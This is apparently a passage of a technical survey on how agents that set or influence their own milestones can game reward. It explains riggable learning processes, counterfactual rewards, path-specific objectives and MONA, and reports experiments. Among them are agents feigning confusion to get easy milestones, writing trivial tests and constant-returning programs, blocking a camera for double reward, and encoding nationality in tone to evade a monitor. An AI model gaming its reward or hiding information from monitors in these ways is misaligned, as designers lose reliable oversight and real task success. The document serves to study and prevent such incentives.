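Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the second case shows that an unriggable process can still be influenced. In a world where the parents disagree, the child becomes a banker if it asks one and a doctor if it asks the other, so no fact about that world determines the child's career independently of whom it asks. Everitt and colleagues describe an uninfluenceable process as one whose expected output is the same whatever the agent does, which is closer to unriggability.

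The difference matters because an agent can abuse a process that is merely unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent earns reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can change the rule so that it earns reward if the other side wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that its reward function rewards a win for White. The agent changes the rule because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

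Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward functions, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. However, the counterpart can produce reward functions that nobody intended. In the parents example, it gives a child whose parents both say "banker" the reward function $1.5R_B - 0.5R_D$.

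Riggable processes can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child who knows both answers still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been better under both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a certain loss.

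### Steering a frozen setter

These definitions carry over to milestones if we treat whatever sets the milestone as the learning process. Suppose a frozen language model writes the coding agent's milestone from the bug report before the agent starts. The agent's actions cannot affect which milestone the model writes, so the process is uninfluenceable, even if the model samples its answer at random.

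Now suppose the designer consults the same model after the agent's first few steps, so that the milestone fits what the agent has found. This creates the path $A_1 \to O_2 \to G_3 \to R_3$, where $O_2$ is the transcript. The model may propose "open the file" if the agent's notes suggest that the agent is lost, or "write a test that reproduces the bug" if they suggest steady progress. The expected returns are the same as when the agent wrote its own milestone, so the agent pretends to be lost whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5.

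Pretending can be worthwhile for the agent even if it does damage. If it wastes time and lowers the chance of repair by 0.05, the easy milestone returns $0.25 + \lambda$ and the demanding one still returns $0.5 + 0.6\lambda$. The agent pretends when $\lambda$ is above 0.625, much as the child accepts a loss to ask its mother.

A designer who looks for steering by monitoring how often the setter issues each milestone would miss the equivalent of the chess swap. Suppose half of all bugs are shallow and half are deep. The setter reads a label and asks for a quick check on shallow bugs and a full reproduction on deep ones. The agent always manages the quick check, but it manages the full reproduction for 90% of shallow bugs and only 20% of deep ones. With correct labels, it reaches its milestone 60% of the time. If it swaps the labels before it knows which kind of bug it faces, it succeeds 95%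 of the time. Half the milestones are full reproductions in both cases, so the swap doesn't change the frequencies the designer monitors.

Even the initial prompt is safe only if the agent did not influence it. An agent that leaves notes in a code repository can affect the milestones for its next task if the setter reads those notes. It has a reason to do so only if it plans or receives reward across tasks.

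### Direct learning

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build a process that the agent cannot steer. The first is direct learning, in which the agent tries to maximize the intended reward $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$. It never observes $\Theta_*$, so it treats what users say and do, written $D_t$, as evidence about $\Theta_*$ and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. In the rocks and diamonds example, if the agent knows that the user's update is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. It would not update on a source it knew to be untrustworthy.

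No arrow leads from the agent's actions to $\Theta_*$, so the agent cannot tamper with it. The agent can still affect the data, but every path from the data to a reward passes through the agent's later actions, as in $D_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$. The only instrumental goal the agent can have for the data is therefore to make them more informative about the intended reward function. This holds only if the data are private and uninformative, in the sense already defined for reward functions, and the reward does not depend directly on them.

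For milestones, the fixed target is the one the user would consider useful, and the agent cannot change it by writing down a different one. Suppose the coding agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the useful milestone is a test and a 10% chance that it is "open the file". Opening the file and stopping is worth $0.3 + 0.1\lambda$. Working on the test is worth $0.5 + 0.64\lambda$, since the agent also opens the file along the way. The more demanding milestone is therefore better at every $\lambda$.

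The agent still has a reason to seek information, so it may ask the user which milestone matters. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might also interrogate the user forcefully.

More basically, the agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from experience how users' behaviour relates to that reward. The designer has to specify the relation. One proposal assumes that users act more or less rationally to get the task done, but this assumption does not hold for data that the agent has corrupted. A wrong assumption can also make the agent dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

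Suppose the designer assumes that users approve only useful milestones, but users actually approve anything that sounds professional. An ideal planner that shares this assumption expects no gain from professional wording, because a Bayesian cannot expect evidence to shift its beliefs in a chosen direction. A trained agent may still learn to use professional wording if the estimated reward is also its training reward, because training reinforces whatever wording raised the estimate.

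### The counterfactual reward function

The second construction does not need a model of how users express their wishes. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with the example of an envelope. If an agent must pursue the goal that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence that goal. If it must pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the goal itself. To prevent this, the agent should pursue the goal that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but it learns nothing from that message about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

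More generally, the designer picks a fixed policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ and defines

$$P(R \mid \eta, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi^{\text{safe}}, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

The original process $\rho$ still turns histories into reward functions, but it uses the histories that $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ would have produced. The resulting function scores the real agent's actions. In rocks and diamonds, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ might walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the reward function would then have rewarded diamonds, so it gathers them.

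Everitt and colleagues claim that if reward functions are private, uninformative and state-based, the agent's only possible instrumental goal regarding the actual function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. This rules out steering but again leaves a motive to gather information.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid with the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks nobody has a reward function halfway between the banker's and the doctor's. The counterfactual agent's reward function is whatever the mother would say if the agent followed $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, which leads to her.

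| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its return by its own function | Its return by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known) | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known) | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each (unknown) | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

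The comparison favours the counterfactual agent because the researchers defined the mother's answer as correct. Still, the standard agent avoids asking when it knows that both parents will say "doctor". A coding agent that decides when to consult a setter could likewise avoid one that it expects to be demanding.

The same construction stops the agent from steering a setter mid-task. If the coding agent works in a sandbox, the designer can copy the starting state and run $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, which could be the model before training. The setter reads that run's transcript and writes a milestone, which then applies to the real agent. Pretending to be lost no longer helps the agent, because the setter never reads the real agent's transcript.

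This method requires a second run with a copy of the agent, and the milestone fits the copy's progress rather than the real agent's. If the real agent has finished its test while the copy is still reading files, it may receive a milestone it has already reached. The method may also discard useful corrections. If the real agent deletes a configuration file by mistake and the user changes the milestone to "restore the file", the change does not count, because $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ would not have deleted the file.

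*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* examines a similar objective for human preferences. The objective scores outcomes by the preferences people would have had if the AI system had done nothing. This gives up any improvement the system could have made to their preferences, and it doesn't remove every incentive to influence them. In one example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. If left alone, he would go on longing for it, so the system encourages him to become a poet and he ends up unhappy.

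### MiRA, a frozen setter in practice

Wang and colleagues trained a web agent, Gemma 3 12B, whose milestones are set by a frozen model. Before the agent acts, their method, MiRA, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the task, a screenshot of the starting page and a few worked examples, and asks for exactly four milestones. If the task is to ask the forum r/sports about running shoes under $100, the milestones are to open the forum, start a new post, write it and submit it.

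Gemini also checks at every step which milestones the agent has reached. Another model, the potential critic, learns from the checks on successful attempts to estimate progress from 0 to 1. The agent's extra reward for a step is proportional to the rise in this estimate, although MiRA does not use the exact form of this reward that would leave the best policy unchanged.

The milestone reward accounts for about 8 percentage points of Gemma's rise from 6.4% to 43.0% on WebArena-Lite, or 13 of the benchmark's 165 tasks, since MiRA without the potential critic levelled off at about 35%. Training on demonstrations had already brought Gemma to 30.9%, and WebRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method, brought the same model to 35.1%.

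Even milestones that the agent did not choose can distract it if their reward is weighted too heavily. On validation tasks, the success rate was 30.9% without the milestone reward, 36.4% with a weight of 0.3, and 25.5% with a weight of 0.8.

The choice of milestones is the only part of the setup that the agent cannot influence at all. Gemini's checks depend on the actions and pages in the agent's record, so the agent might still fool the grader. The potential critic keeps learning from the agent's attempts, and the agent's failures determine which tasks the agent practises next. As with a live grader, an agent that cares only about the current attempt has no incentive to exploit these last two forms of influence.

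Wang and colleagues also let Gemini 2.5 Pro track its own progress through milestones while it browsed, without any further training. Its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%. Using milestones without training on them corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, so the model had no reward to gain from making the milestones easy.

### Poor setters and stale milestones

Freezing the setter keeps the agent's bad motives out of the choice of milestone, but it also keeps out the agent's judgment. Suppose a frozen setter gives the coding agent the demanding milestone 80% of the time and the easy one otherwise. The agent then repairs the bug with probability $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.46$. If the agent chose for itself, that probability would be 0.5 when $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and 0.3 when $\lambda$ is above 0.5. Freezing the setter therefore helps only when the agent would otherwise choose the easy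 milestone.

MiRA's milestones were useful but imperfect. Of the attempts that completed all four, 79% succeeded at the task. About 40% of successful attempts missed at least one milestone, which suggests that the agent sometimes found a valid route that was not in the plan. A setter that is given only the starting page cannot revise its plan when this happens.

The quality of the setter also matters when the criteria are for whole answers. In *EvoRubric* (2026), a medical model trained against fixed grading criteria scored 38.89 on HealthBench when a language model had written the criteria and 41.83 when experts had. When the criteria changed during training, the scores were 45.13 and 44.64 respectively, so starting with the language model's criteria was no longer a disadvantage. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports similar gains across eight benchmarks, where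 criteria that developed along with the model beat fixed ones from GPT-4.1 by an average of 2.0 points and fixed ones from the smaller Qwen3-8B by 2.9.

Fixed criteria can be too narrow from the start. *DR Tulu* (2025) gives a deliberately simple example in which a model must write a comprehensive survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a technique that lets language models look things up. The initial criterion requires only that the answer mention the first paper to propose the technique, so a single sentence can satisfy it.

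Good criteria can also stop being useful as the agent improves. Since GRPO compares attempts with each other, the reward for a milestone has no effect once every attempt reaches it. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addressed this while training a small model to write video scripts. The model wrote eight scripts for each request. When all eight received full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 compared them and could replace that criterion with one about a remaining flaw. The new criterion distinguished between the same eight scripts in 78% of cases.

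Replacing criteria in this way raised the average quality score from 71.98 to 75.80 out of 100. GPT-5.4 also gave these scores, but human raters favored the new model too, preferring its script in 38 of 60 pairs and the other model's in 13.

The remedy again gives the model some influence over its criteria, because the replacements depend on what it has just written. A criterion stays in place as long as at least one of the eight scripts falls short of full marks, so a model that planned across attempts could protect an easy criterion by occasionally failing it. GRPO does not directly reward this, since the script that fails receives a lower score than the others. So refreshing milestones only between attempts is much safer than consulting the setter during an attempt.

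A designer may also need to replace a bad setter. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable, so the designer has to decide a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about the process. The agent would then not resist a replacement, but it also would not protect a good setter from sabotage.

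## Withholding milestone reward from the choice of milestone

A frozen setter gains nothing from easy milestones, but it also never gets better at choosing milestones. Designers can instead let the agent write its own milestones and use the milestone reward to reinforce the work of reaching them but not the choice of milestone.

### How training credits the milestone text

A language agent produces its side of an attempt as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let $g$ be the text of the milestone and $a$ everything the agent writes afterwards. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, change the model's weights in the direction

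$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_{\text{task}} + \lambda C)\,(\nabla \log \pi(g) + \nabla \log \pi(a \mid g))\big].$$

Here $\pi(g)$ is the probability that the model writes $g$, and $\nabla \log \pi(g)$ is the change in the weights that makes $g$ more likely. The same reward multiplies both terms, so when the agent reaches its milestone, training reinforces the milestone text as well as the work, even if the agent succeeded only because the milestone was easy.

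In the bug-fix example, suppose the agent writes "open the file" with probability $x$ and "write a test that reproduces the bug" otherwise. Suppose also that a single number $\theta$ in the model controls this choice, with $x = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. On average, the milestone term then pushes $\theta$ by

$$x(1-x)\,[(0.3 + \lambda) - (0.5 + 0.6\lambda)] = x(1-x)(0.4\lambda - 0.2).$$

When $\lambda$ is above 0.5, the push is positive, so training makes the agent choose the easy milestone more often. The threshold is the same for an ideal planner, but here the agent doesn't need to plan or even notice that one milestone is easier.

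The remedy is to credit the milestone text with the task reward only:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{task}}\,\nabla \log \pi(g) + (R_{\text{task}} + \lambda C)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid g)\big].$$

The push on $\theta$ is now $x(1-x)(0.3 - 0.5)$, which is negative for any $\lambda$. Once the agent has chosen the test, it still earns $\lambda$ for writing one that works, so the extra reward continues to guide its work. A TI-considering agent also uses the values 0.3 and 0.5 when only the task reward applies. A trained agent learns them by trial and error.

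The new rule in effect splits the agent into a setter, rewarded only for repairs, and a worker, rewarded for repairs and milestones. The setter's best choice therefore depends on how the worker behaves. If $\lambda$ is so large that the worker spends too long perfecting its test, the chance of a repair under the demanding milestone might fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Training would then favour "open the file", which gives a 0.3 chance of a repair. The easy milestone is better for the task with that worker, and the designer should lower $\lambda$.

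The main drawback is that the setter has to learn from the sparse task reward that milestones were meant to supplement. If the agent succeeds in 2% of its attempts, about 85% of groups of eight contain no success. Task reward is then the same across the group, so GRPO leaves the milestone text unchanged. Even if two milestones lead to success rates of 30% and 50%, the agent needs about 46 attempts with each before the expected difference is twice its standard error.

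In *WebAnchor*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) credited plans separately when training web-search agents, but gave no milestone reward. They compared three methods. Ordinary GRPO trained on whole attempts and rewarded correct final answers. The other two added a first stage that updated only the opening plan. One rewarded the plan when the final answer was correct, and the other used a language model to score the plan on qualities such as how fully it covered the conditions in the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long searches.

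| Size of model | Ordinary GRPO | Plan first, rewarded for the final answer | Plan first, rewarded for its quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 5.1 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 billion | 6.3 | 9.3 | 11.6 |
| 30 billion | 44.0 | 43.3 | 46.0 |

Giving the plan separate credit based on the final answer helped the two smaller models but not the largest. Scoring the plan directly avoids waiting for a rare success and worked better at every model size. But it also gives the agent a reason to write plans that merely look good to the scorer.

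### Which text counts as the choice

A language agent usually reasons before it commits to a milestone. It might write "the test could fail, so I'll pick something safe" and then set the milestone "open the file". If the designer withholds milestone reward only from the line that states the milestone, the reasoning before it still earns $\lambda$, and training reinforces reasoning that leads to easy milestones.

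Milestones written halfway through raise the same problem. An action at step 3 may lead the agent to write an easy milestone at step 5. If that action receives credit for the milestone, the agent can learn to take actions that lead to easy milestones.

The designer can cover both cases by crediting each token with the task reward and the reward for the milestone in force when the agent wrote that token, but not the reward for any later milestone. This applies the principle of current-reward-function optimization to individual tokens. To follow the principle exactly, the designer would also have to keep scoring the old milestone after the agent replaced it.

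### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed the general form of this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They consider parts of the world that an agent should not use as a means to reward, such as the political opinions of a recommender system's users. They call such a part "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. The designer trains the agent on only the effects of its actions that do not pass through users' opinions, instead of trying to reward the right opinions.

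To define a path-specific effect, the designer draws the causal diagram, chooses which arrows to include, and picks a default action $\bar a$. Each variable responds to the action the agent is considering through the included arrows, while the excluded arrows pass on the values they would have carried under $\bar a$. The path-specific effect is the resulting utility minus the utility under $\bar a$. An agent trained on this effect has no incentive to use the excluded arrows, because its action doesn't change the values they pass on in this calculation.

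Farquhar and colleagues do not discuss milestones, but the definition applies to them directly. The diagram for a milestone written before work begins is:

```
milestone ---> later work ---> result ---> task reward
    |                            |
    |                            v
    +-------------------> milestone reward
```

The designer wants to keep the arrow from the milestone to the later work, since guidance is the purpose of a milestone, and to exclude the arrow from the milestone to its own reward:

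```
milestone ---> later work ---> result ---> task reward
                                 |
                                 v
default milestone ------> milestone reward
```

When choosing a milestone $g$, the agent now tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{task}}(S_g) + \lambda\, C(S_g, \bar g)\big],$$

where $S_g$ is the result of working under $g$ and $\bar g$ is the default milestone. What the agent writes affects what it achieves but no longer affects the standard for the extra reward.

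The table applies this to the bug-fix example. It assumes that an agent working on a test also opens the file, and that an agent whose milestone is only to open the file still writes a working test 10% of the time.

| Default milestone | Value of writing "open the file" | Value of writing "write a test" |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.3$ | $0.5$ |
| "Open the file" | $0.3 + \lambda$ | $0.5 + \lambda$ |
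| "Write a test" | $0.3 + 0.1\lambda$ | $0.5 + 0.6\lambda$ |

The demanding milestone is better at every $\lambda$ in all three rows. With no default milestone, the objective is just the task reward, so crediting the milestone text with only the task reward is a special case of a path-specific objective.

The agent's valuation of the milestones depends on which arrows the designer excludes. Farquhar and colleagues' main result concerns excluding every arrow into the delicate part of the world. If the whole milestone counted as delicate, its influence on the later work would not count either, and the agent would value both milestones at 0.3, as a TI-ignoring agent does.

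Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals fit their framework and differ only in how they set the default. Current-reward-function optimization freezes the reward function at its present value. The counterfactual reward function uses the value that would have resulted from a policy the designer trusts.

To compute a path-specific objective, a designer needs a causal diagram, a default action, and an estimate of what the excluded variables would have been under that default. The estimate must not depend on what the agent does. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone generally cannot measure these effects, because the same state would have to respond to both the agent's action and the default action at once. A simulator can compute both responses under further assumptions.

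Milestones are an unusually easy case because the designer's own training program computes the milestone reward. After an attempt, the program can check the same transcript against $\bar g$ instead of $g$, without estimating how people or the world would have behaved.

### Influence without an incentive

Removing an incentive does not prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "stable" if side effects on it are unlikely to be harmful, and they warn that their method is safe only when that part is stable.

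They tested this in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten topics. The system earned reward for clicks, and users grew more interested in whatever topics it showed them. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, so the procedure for selecting the best systems ignored any benefit from changing them. Preferences still drifted, but more slowly and without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations moved them somewhat, and accurate ones moved them more because an accurate system shows people the same topics repeatedly.

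An agent with no incentive to write easy milestones may still write them. Many plans in its original training text may begin with a step like "open the file", and the new credit rule discourages the habit of starting this way only to the extent that it reduces task success. If two milestones lead to the same number of repairs, the agent has no incentive to choose the more demanding one.

### MONA and the agent that writes its own tests

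Crediting a milestone with task reward presupposes a task reward that the designer can trust. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied agents whose long plans might earn high reward in ways that nobody recognizes as cheating. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In state $s_i$, the agent learns the action $a_i$ that maximizes

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

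where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the rewards of all later steps. Under MONA, the agent can still learn to act with foresight, but the foresight comes from the overseer.

A step is not optimized for later rewards, so the causal diagram has no path from the step through those rewards to the step's utility. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, although it does have an incentive to impress the overseer.

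One of their experiments is almost a pure case of self-set milestones. The agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first reads a short programming problem and writes ten tests for it. It then sees the problem together with its tests and writes a program. The two steps earn reward as follows:

- For the tests, a frozen copy of the same model checks whether each one uses a valid input and states the correct output. A test scores 1 if it does both, 0.3 if it does one, and 0 otherwise. The checker ignores whether the tests cover the problem well. This reward has a weight of 0.1.
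- For the program, the reward is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

The agent also loses a small amount of reward for the wrong number of tests and for bad formatting. Code that crashes the testing system earns −1, but this almost never happened. The researchers trained the agent on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. Each problem came with 10 to 20 reference tests, which measured the agent's real success but did not affect its reward. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They suspect that this instruction affected how the model explored.

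They trained ten agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the tests with the reward for the program. An ordinary agent could therefore earn about 0.1 for the quality of its tests and up to 1 for passing them.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent wrote better programs, but the ordinary agents' tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letter of every word, an ordinary agent tested only single words and the empty string. A MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string of one space.

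After about 500 steps, the ordinary agents typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, the test was a list already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. The length penalty may have encouraged this, since such a program is shorter than one that sorts. Later in training, the ordinary agents wrote programs that returned a constant. They received more reward than the MONA agents but did worse on the reference tests, while the MONA agents kept improving.

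MONA did not reward demanding tests. The checker gave full marks to ten copies of a correct trivial test, and the immediate reward may even have slightly favoured simple tests, since they are easier to get right. But MONA removed the much larger reward for being able to pass the tests later. That was enough because the model's tests were usable to begin with. If the model had tended to write trivial tests from the start, this checker would have done little to improve them.

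MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. For example, the agent could look up each test and write a program that returns the expected output. Likewise, if one training step covered both writing a milestone and reaching it, the agent would be rewarded within that step for choosing an easy milestone. The designer therefore has to end the step as soon as the agent has written the milestone.

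Another experiment suggests that this kind of training can correct an agent that already tampers with its reward. On a small grid, an agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, where a camera detects the box and ends the episode. The agent can instead block the camera and push in both boxes for twice the reward. The experiment started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to push in only one box.

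### Forecasts and trial runs

In the bug-fix example, a MONA overseer would read the proposed milestone and forecast the chance of a repair. Training favours the test as long as the overseer rates it above opening the file. Since the true chances are 0.5 and 0.3, two forecasts that are each wrong by less than 0.1 still give the right order. The overseer can also make these forecasts from the first attempt, before the agent has repaired any bugs.

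The drawback of MONA is that the agent learns only strategies whose value the overseer can see. If an odd milestone would raise the chance of a repair to 0.8 for reasons the overseer does not understand, an agent credited with task reward could discover this, but a MONA agent could not. Farquhar and colleagues accepted this drawback for future systems whose plans people cannot evaluate, but did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

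Farquhar and colleagues found that the cheating can come back if the designer replaces the forecast with a trial, in which a frozen model continues from the agent's step and the designer sees how well it does. Their agent summarized loan applications and then decided on each one from its summary alone. They built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

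With ordinary training, the agent learned to describe applicants of one nationality in gloomier terms and to decide accordingly. MONA prevented this when the monitor's judgment served as the approval. But when a frozen model made the decision from each summary and its reward served as the approval, the agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because the frozen model responded to tone too.

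A trial run of a milestone is only as safe as the reward used to score it. If that reward measures real repairs, the setter can learn which milestones help the frozen worker make them, but if it relies on a flawed check, the setter can learn milestones that lead the worker to exploit the flaw.

### Planners paid through an executor

Some recent systems pay a planner according to how well another model, the executor, does with its plan. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, trained such a planner, called EAGLET. Two frozen executors attempt each task with and without the plan. Both are versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but one has had extra training on the tasks. From each executor the plan earns

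$$\mathbb{1}[r_{\text{with}} > r_{\text{without}}]\,(1 + \alpha)^{n - m},$$

where $r$ is the share of the task completed, $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of steps taken without and with the plan, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Si and colleagues call the sum over both executors the "executor capability gain reward". The planner also earns a point for correct formatting. It earns nothing for a plan that is merely easy to follow.

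They tested variants of the reward on the household tasks of ALFWorld, with GPT-4.1 as the executor.

| Training of the planner | Tasks GPT-4.1 completed |
|---|---|
| No planner | 75.5% |
| Imitation of good plans only | 79.6% |
| Then rewarded for the untrained executor's success | 81.5% |
| Then rewarded for the untrained executor's gain | 82.7% |
| Then rewarded for the trained executor's gain | 80.0% |
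| Then rewarded for both executors' gains | 84.0% |

Rewarding task success alone already improved on imitation, and the full reward added another 2.5 percentage points, or about 7 of the 274 test tasks. The trained executor was a poor source of reward by itself because it already succeeded on 85–89% of tasks. Completion is all or nothing in ALFWorld, so a plan earns reward only where the executor fails without it.

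The comparison is also noisy if the executor runs only once with the plan and once without. Even if the plan is useless, an executor that succeeds half the time will fail without it and succeed with it in 25% of cases. The reward also depends heavily on speed, since saving ten steps multiplies it by about 6.

A planner whose reward depends on frozen executors' results can also help executors it wasn't trained with. EAGLET's plans raised GPT-5's average score across three benchmarks from 84.5 to 88.1, although GPT-5 wasn't used in training the planner.

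Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, combined an executor's results with a judgment of the plan's quality. In their method, TRACELIFT, a planner writes out its reasoning $p$, and a frozen executor uses it to write a program or solve a mathematics problem. The planner's reward is

$$0.5\,V + 0.5\,Q(p)\,\big(\hat s(p) - \hat s_0\big).$$

$V$ is 1 if the result is correct, and $Q$ is a quality score between 0 and 1 from a separate model. $\hat s(p)$ and $\hat s_0$ are the executor's success rates with and without the reasoning, each estimated from three runs.

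With Qwen2.5-7B as both planner and executor, the untrained pair solved 50.5% of programming problems. Rewarding only correct results raised this to 52.3%, and using the full reward raised it to 54.9%. When Han and colleagues kept the quality score but stopped multiplying it by the executor's gain, the pair solved 51.6%, slightly worse than when the reward ignored quality. Reasoning can read well without helping the executor. Keeping the multiplied term but removing $V$ gave 52.7%.

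These differences are small. Estimating the gain from one run instead of three gave 53.8%, and estimating it from five gave 53.2%. More runs should make the estimate more accurate, so a difference of a point or two may be partly due to chance. But the advantage over rewarding results alone appeared in all three model families tested, on both programming and mathematics.

Multiplying by $Q$ is essential because subtracting $\hat s_0$ from the success rate would have no effect by itself. GRPO compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same problem, and $\hat s_0$ is the same for all of them. Multiplying by $Q$ rewards good-looking reasoning when it helps and penalizes it when it does harm. As a side effect, harmful reasoning is penalized less if it also looks bad.

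In the bug-fix example, an executor without a milestone might repair the bug 30% of the time. Opening the file then has a gain of 0 and the test has a gain of 0.2, so the planner prefers the test. But it would prefer writing a complete repair into the plan to either milestone. Rewarding the planner through an executor encourages any text that helps the executor, whether or not it states a checkable goal, so a designer who needs such goals has to require them separately.

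### When setter and worker share weights

EAGLET and TRACELIFT keep the planner and the executor separate, so rewards for one do not change the other. An agent that sets its own milestones usually writes and pursues them with the same weights. Withholding milestone reward from the milestone text therefore prevents that reward from reinforcing the text directly, but other updates to the shared weights may still change which milestones the agent writes.

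Suppose training reinforces some piece of work $a$ with credit $w$ and learning rate $\eta$. The log-probability of writing a milestone $g'$ then changes by approximately

$$\eta\, w\, \nabla \log \pi(g') \cdot \nabla \log \pi(a \mid g).$$

This product is zero with separate weights, but with shared weights it can be positive if the work resembles the milestone, for example when the agent writes "I have now opened the file, as planned".

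The usual way of computing credit, as in GRPO, makes this worse because it subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each attempt's reward. If half the attempts in the bug-fix example use each milestone, agents reach their milestone 80% of the time overall. Work that follows "open the file" then receives an average milestone credit of $+0.2\lambda$, and work that follows the demanding milestone receives $-0.2\lambda$. Training therefore reinforces the sentences that accompany easy milestones, even though the milestones receive no such credit.

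A designer can remove this bias by comparing attempts only with others that had the same milestone. Every agent that sets out to open the file succeeds, so its milestone credit is zero. An agent that writes a working test still receives positive credit, because other agents with that milestone failed. This method requires several attempts for each milestone instead of one.

The MONA experiment gives some evidence that separation can work even with shared weights. One model wrote both the tests and the programs, so the reward for passing the tests also changed the weights that wrote the tests, but the MONA agents did not start writing trivial tests. The experiment covered one model and short programming problems, so the result may not hold over longer training.

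TRACELIFT offers a rough measure of influence in the other direction, from planning to work. Han and colleagues trained only the planner's reasoning, then had the planner, instead of the frozen executor, write the final answers to mathematics problems. If the training had greatly changed how the model completes a solution, accuracy should have differed clearly between the two. Switching to the planner raised accuracy by 1.0 percentage point for one model and lowered it by 1.0 for another and 0.1 for the third.

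## Milestone rewards that cancel out over an episode

Potential-based reward shaping gives milestone reward for everything the agent does but takes all of it back before the episode ends, so milestones affect when the agent receives reward but not how much it receives in total. Unlike withholding milestone reward from the text where the agent chooses its milestones, this method doesn't require anyone to decide which text counts as the choice. Researchers developed it for extra rewards that a designer fixes in advance, but it extends to self-set milestones if the designer also deducts reward when the agent changes them.

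### Paying for progress and charging for its loss

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites an experiment in which an agent had to learn to ride a bicycle to a goal. The experimenters rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher the more progress the state represents. For a step from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives the extra reward

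$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Progress earns reward, and losing progress costs about as much.

Klassen illustrates this with a row of squares on which each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100, without discounting. If each move towards the goal also gives a bonus of 3, the agent gains 2 by moving forward and loses 1 by moving back, so it can gain 1 per round trip forever. If the extra reward instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 per square towards the goal, the agent loses 4 by moving back. It then loses 2 per round trip, as it would with no extra reward.

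The same cancellation happens over any episode. Adding up the discounted extra rewards for an episode of $N$ steps gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent gains the potential of each intermediate state when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, so only the terms for the first and last states remain in the total. The agent cannot change its starting state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ does not affect its choices. If the final term is zero or vanishes, the best policies are the same with and without the extra reward.

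This holds however badly the designer chooses $\Phi$. Every policy loses the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, when it starts from state $s$, so the method also preserves the ranking of imperfect policies. That matters because even a good milestone is useful only to an agent whose work is imperfect.

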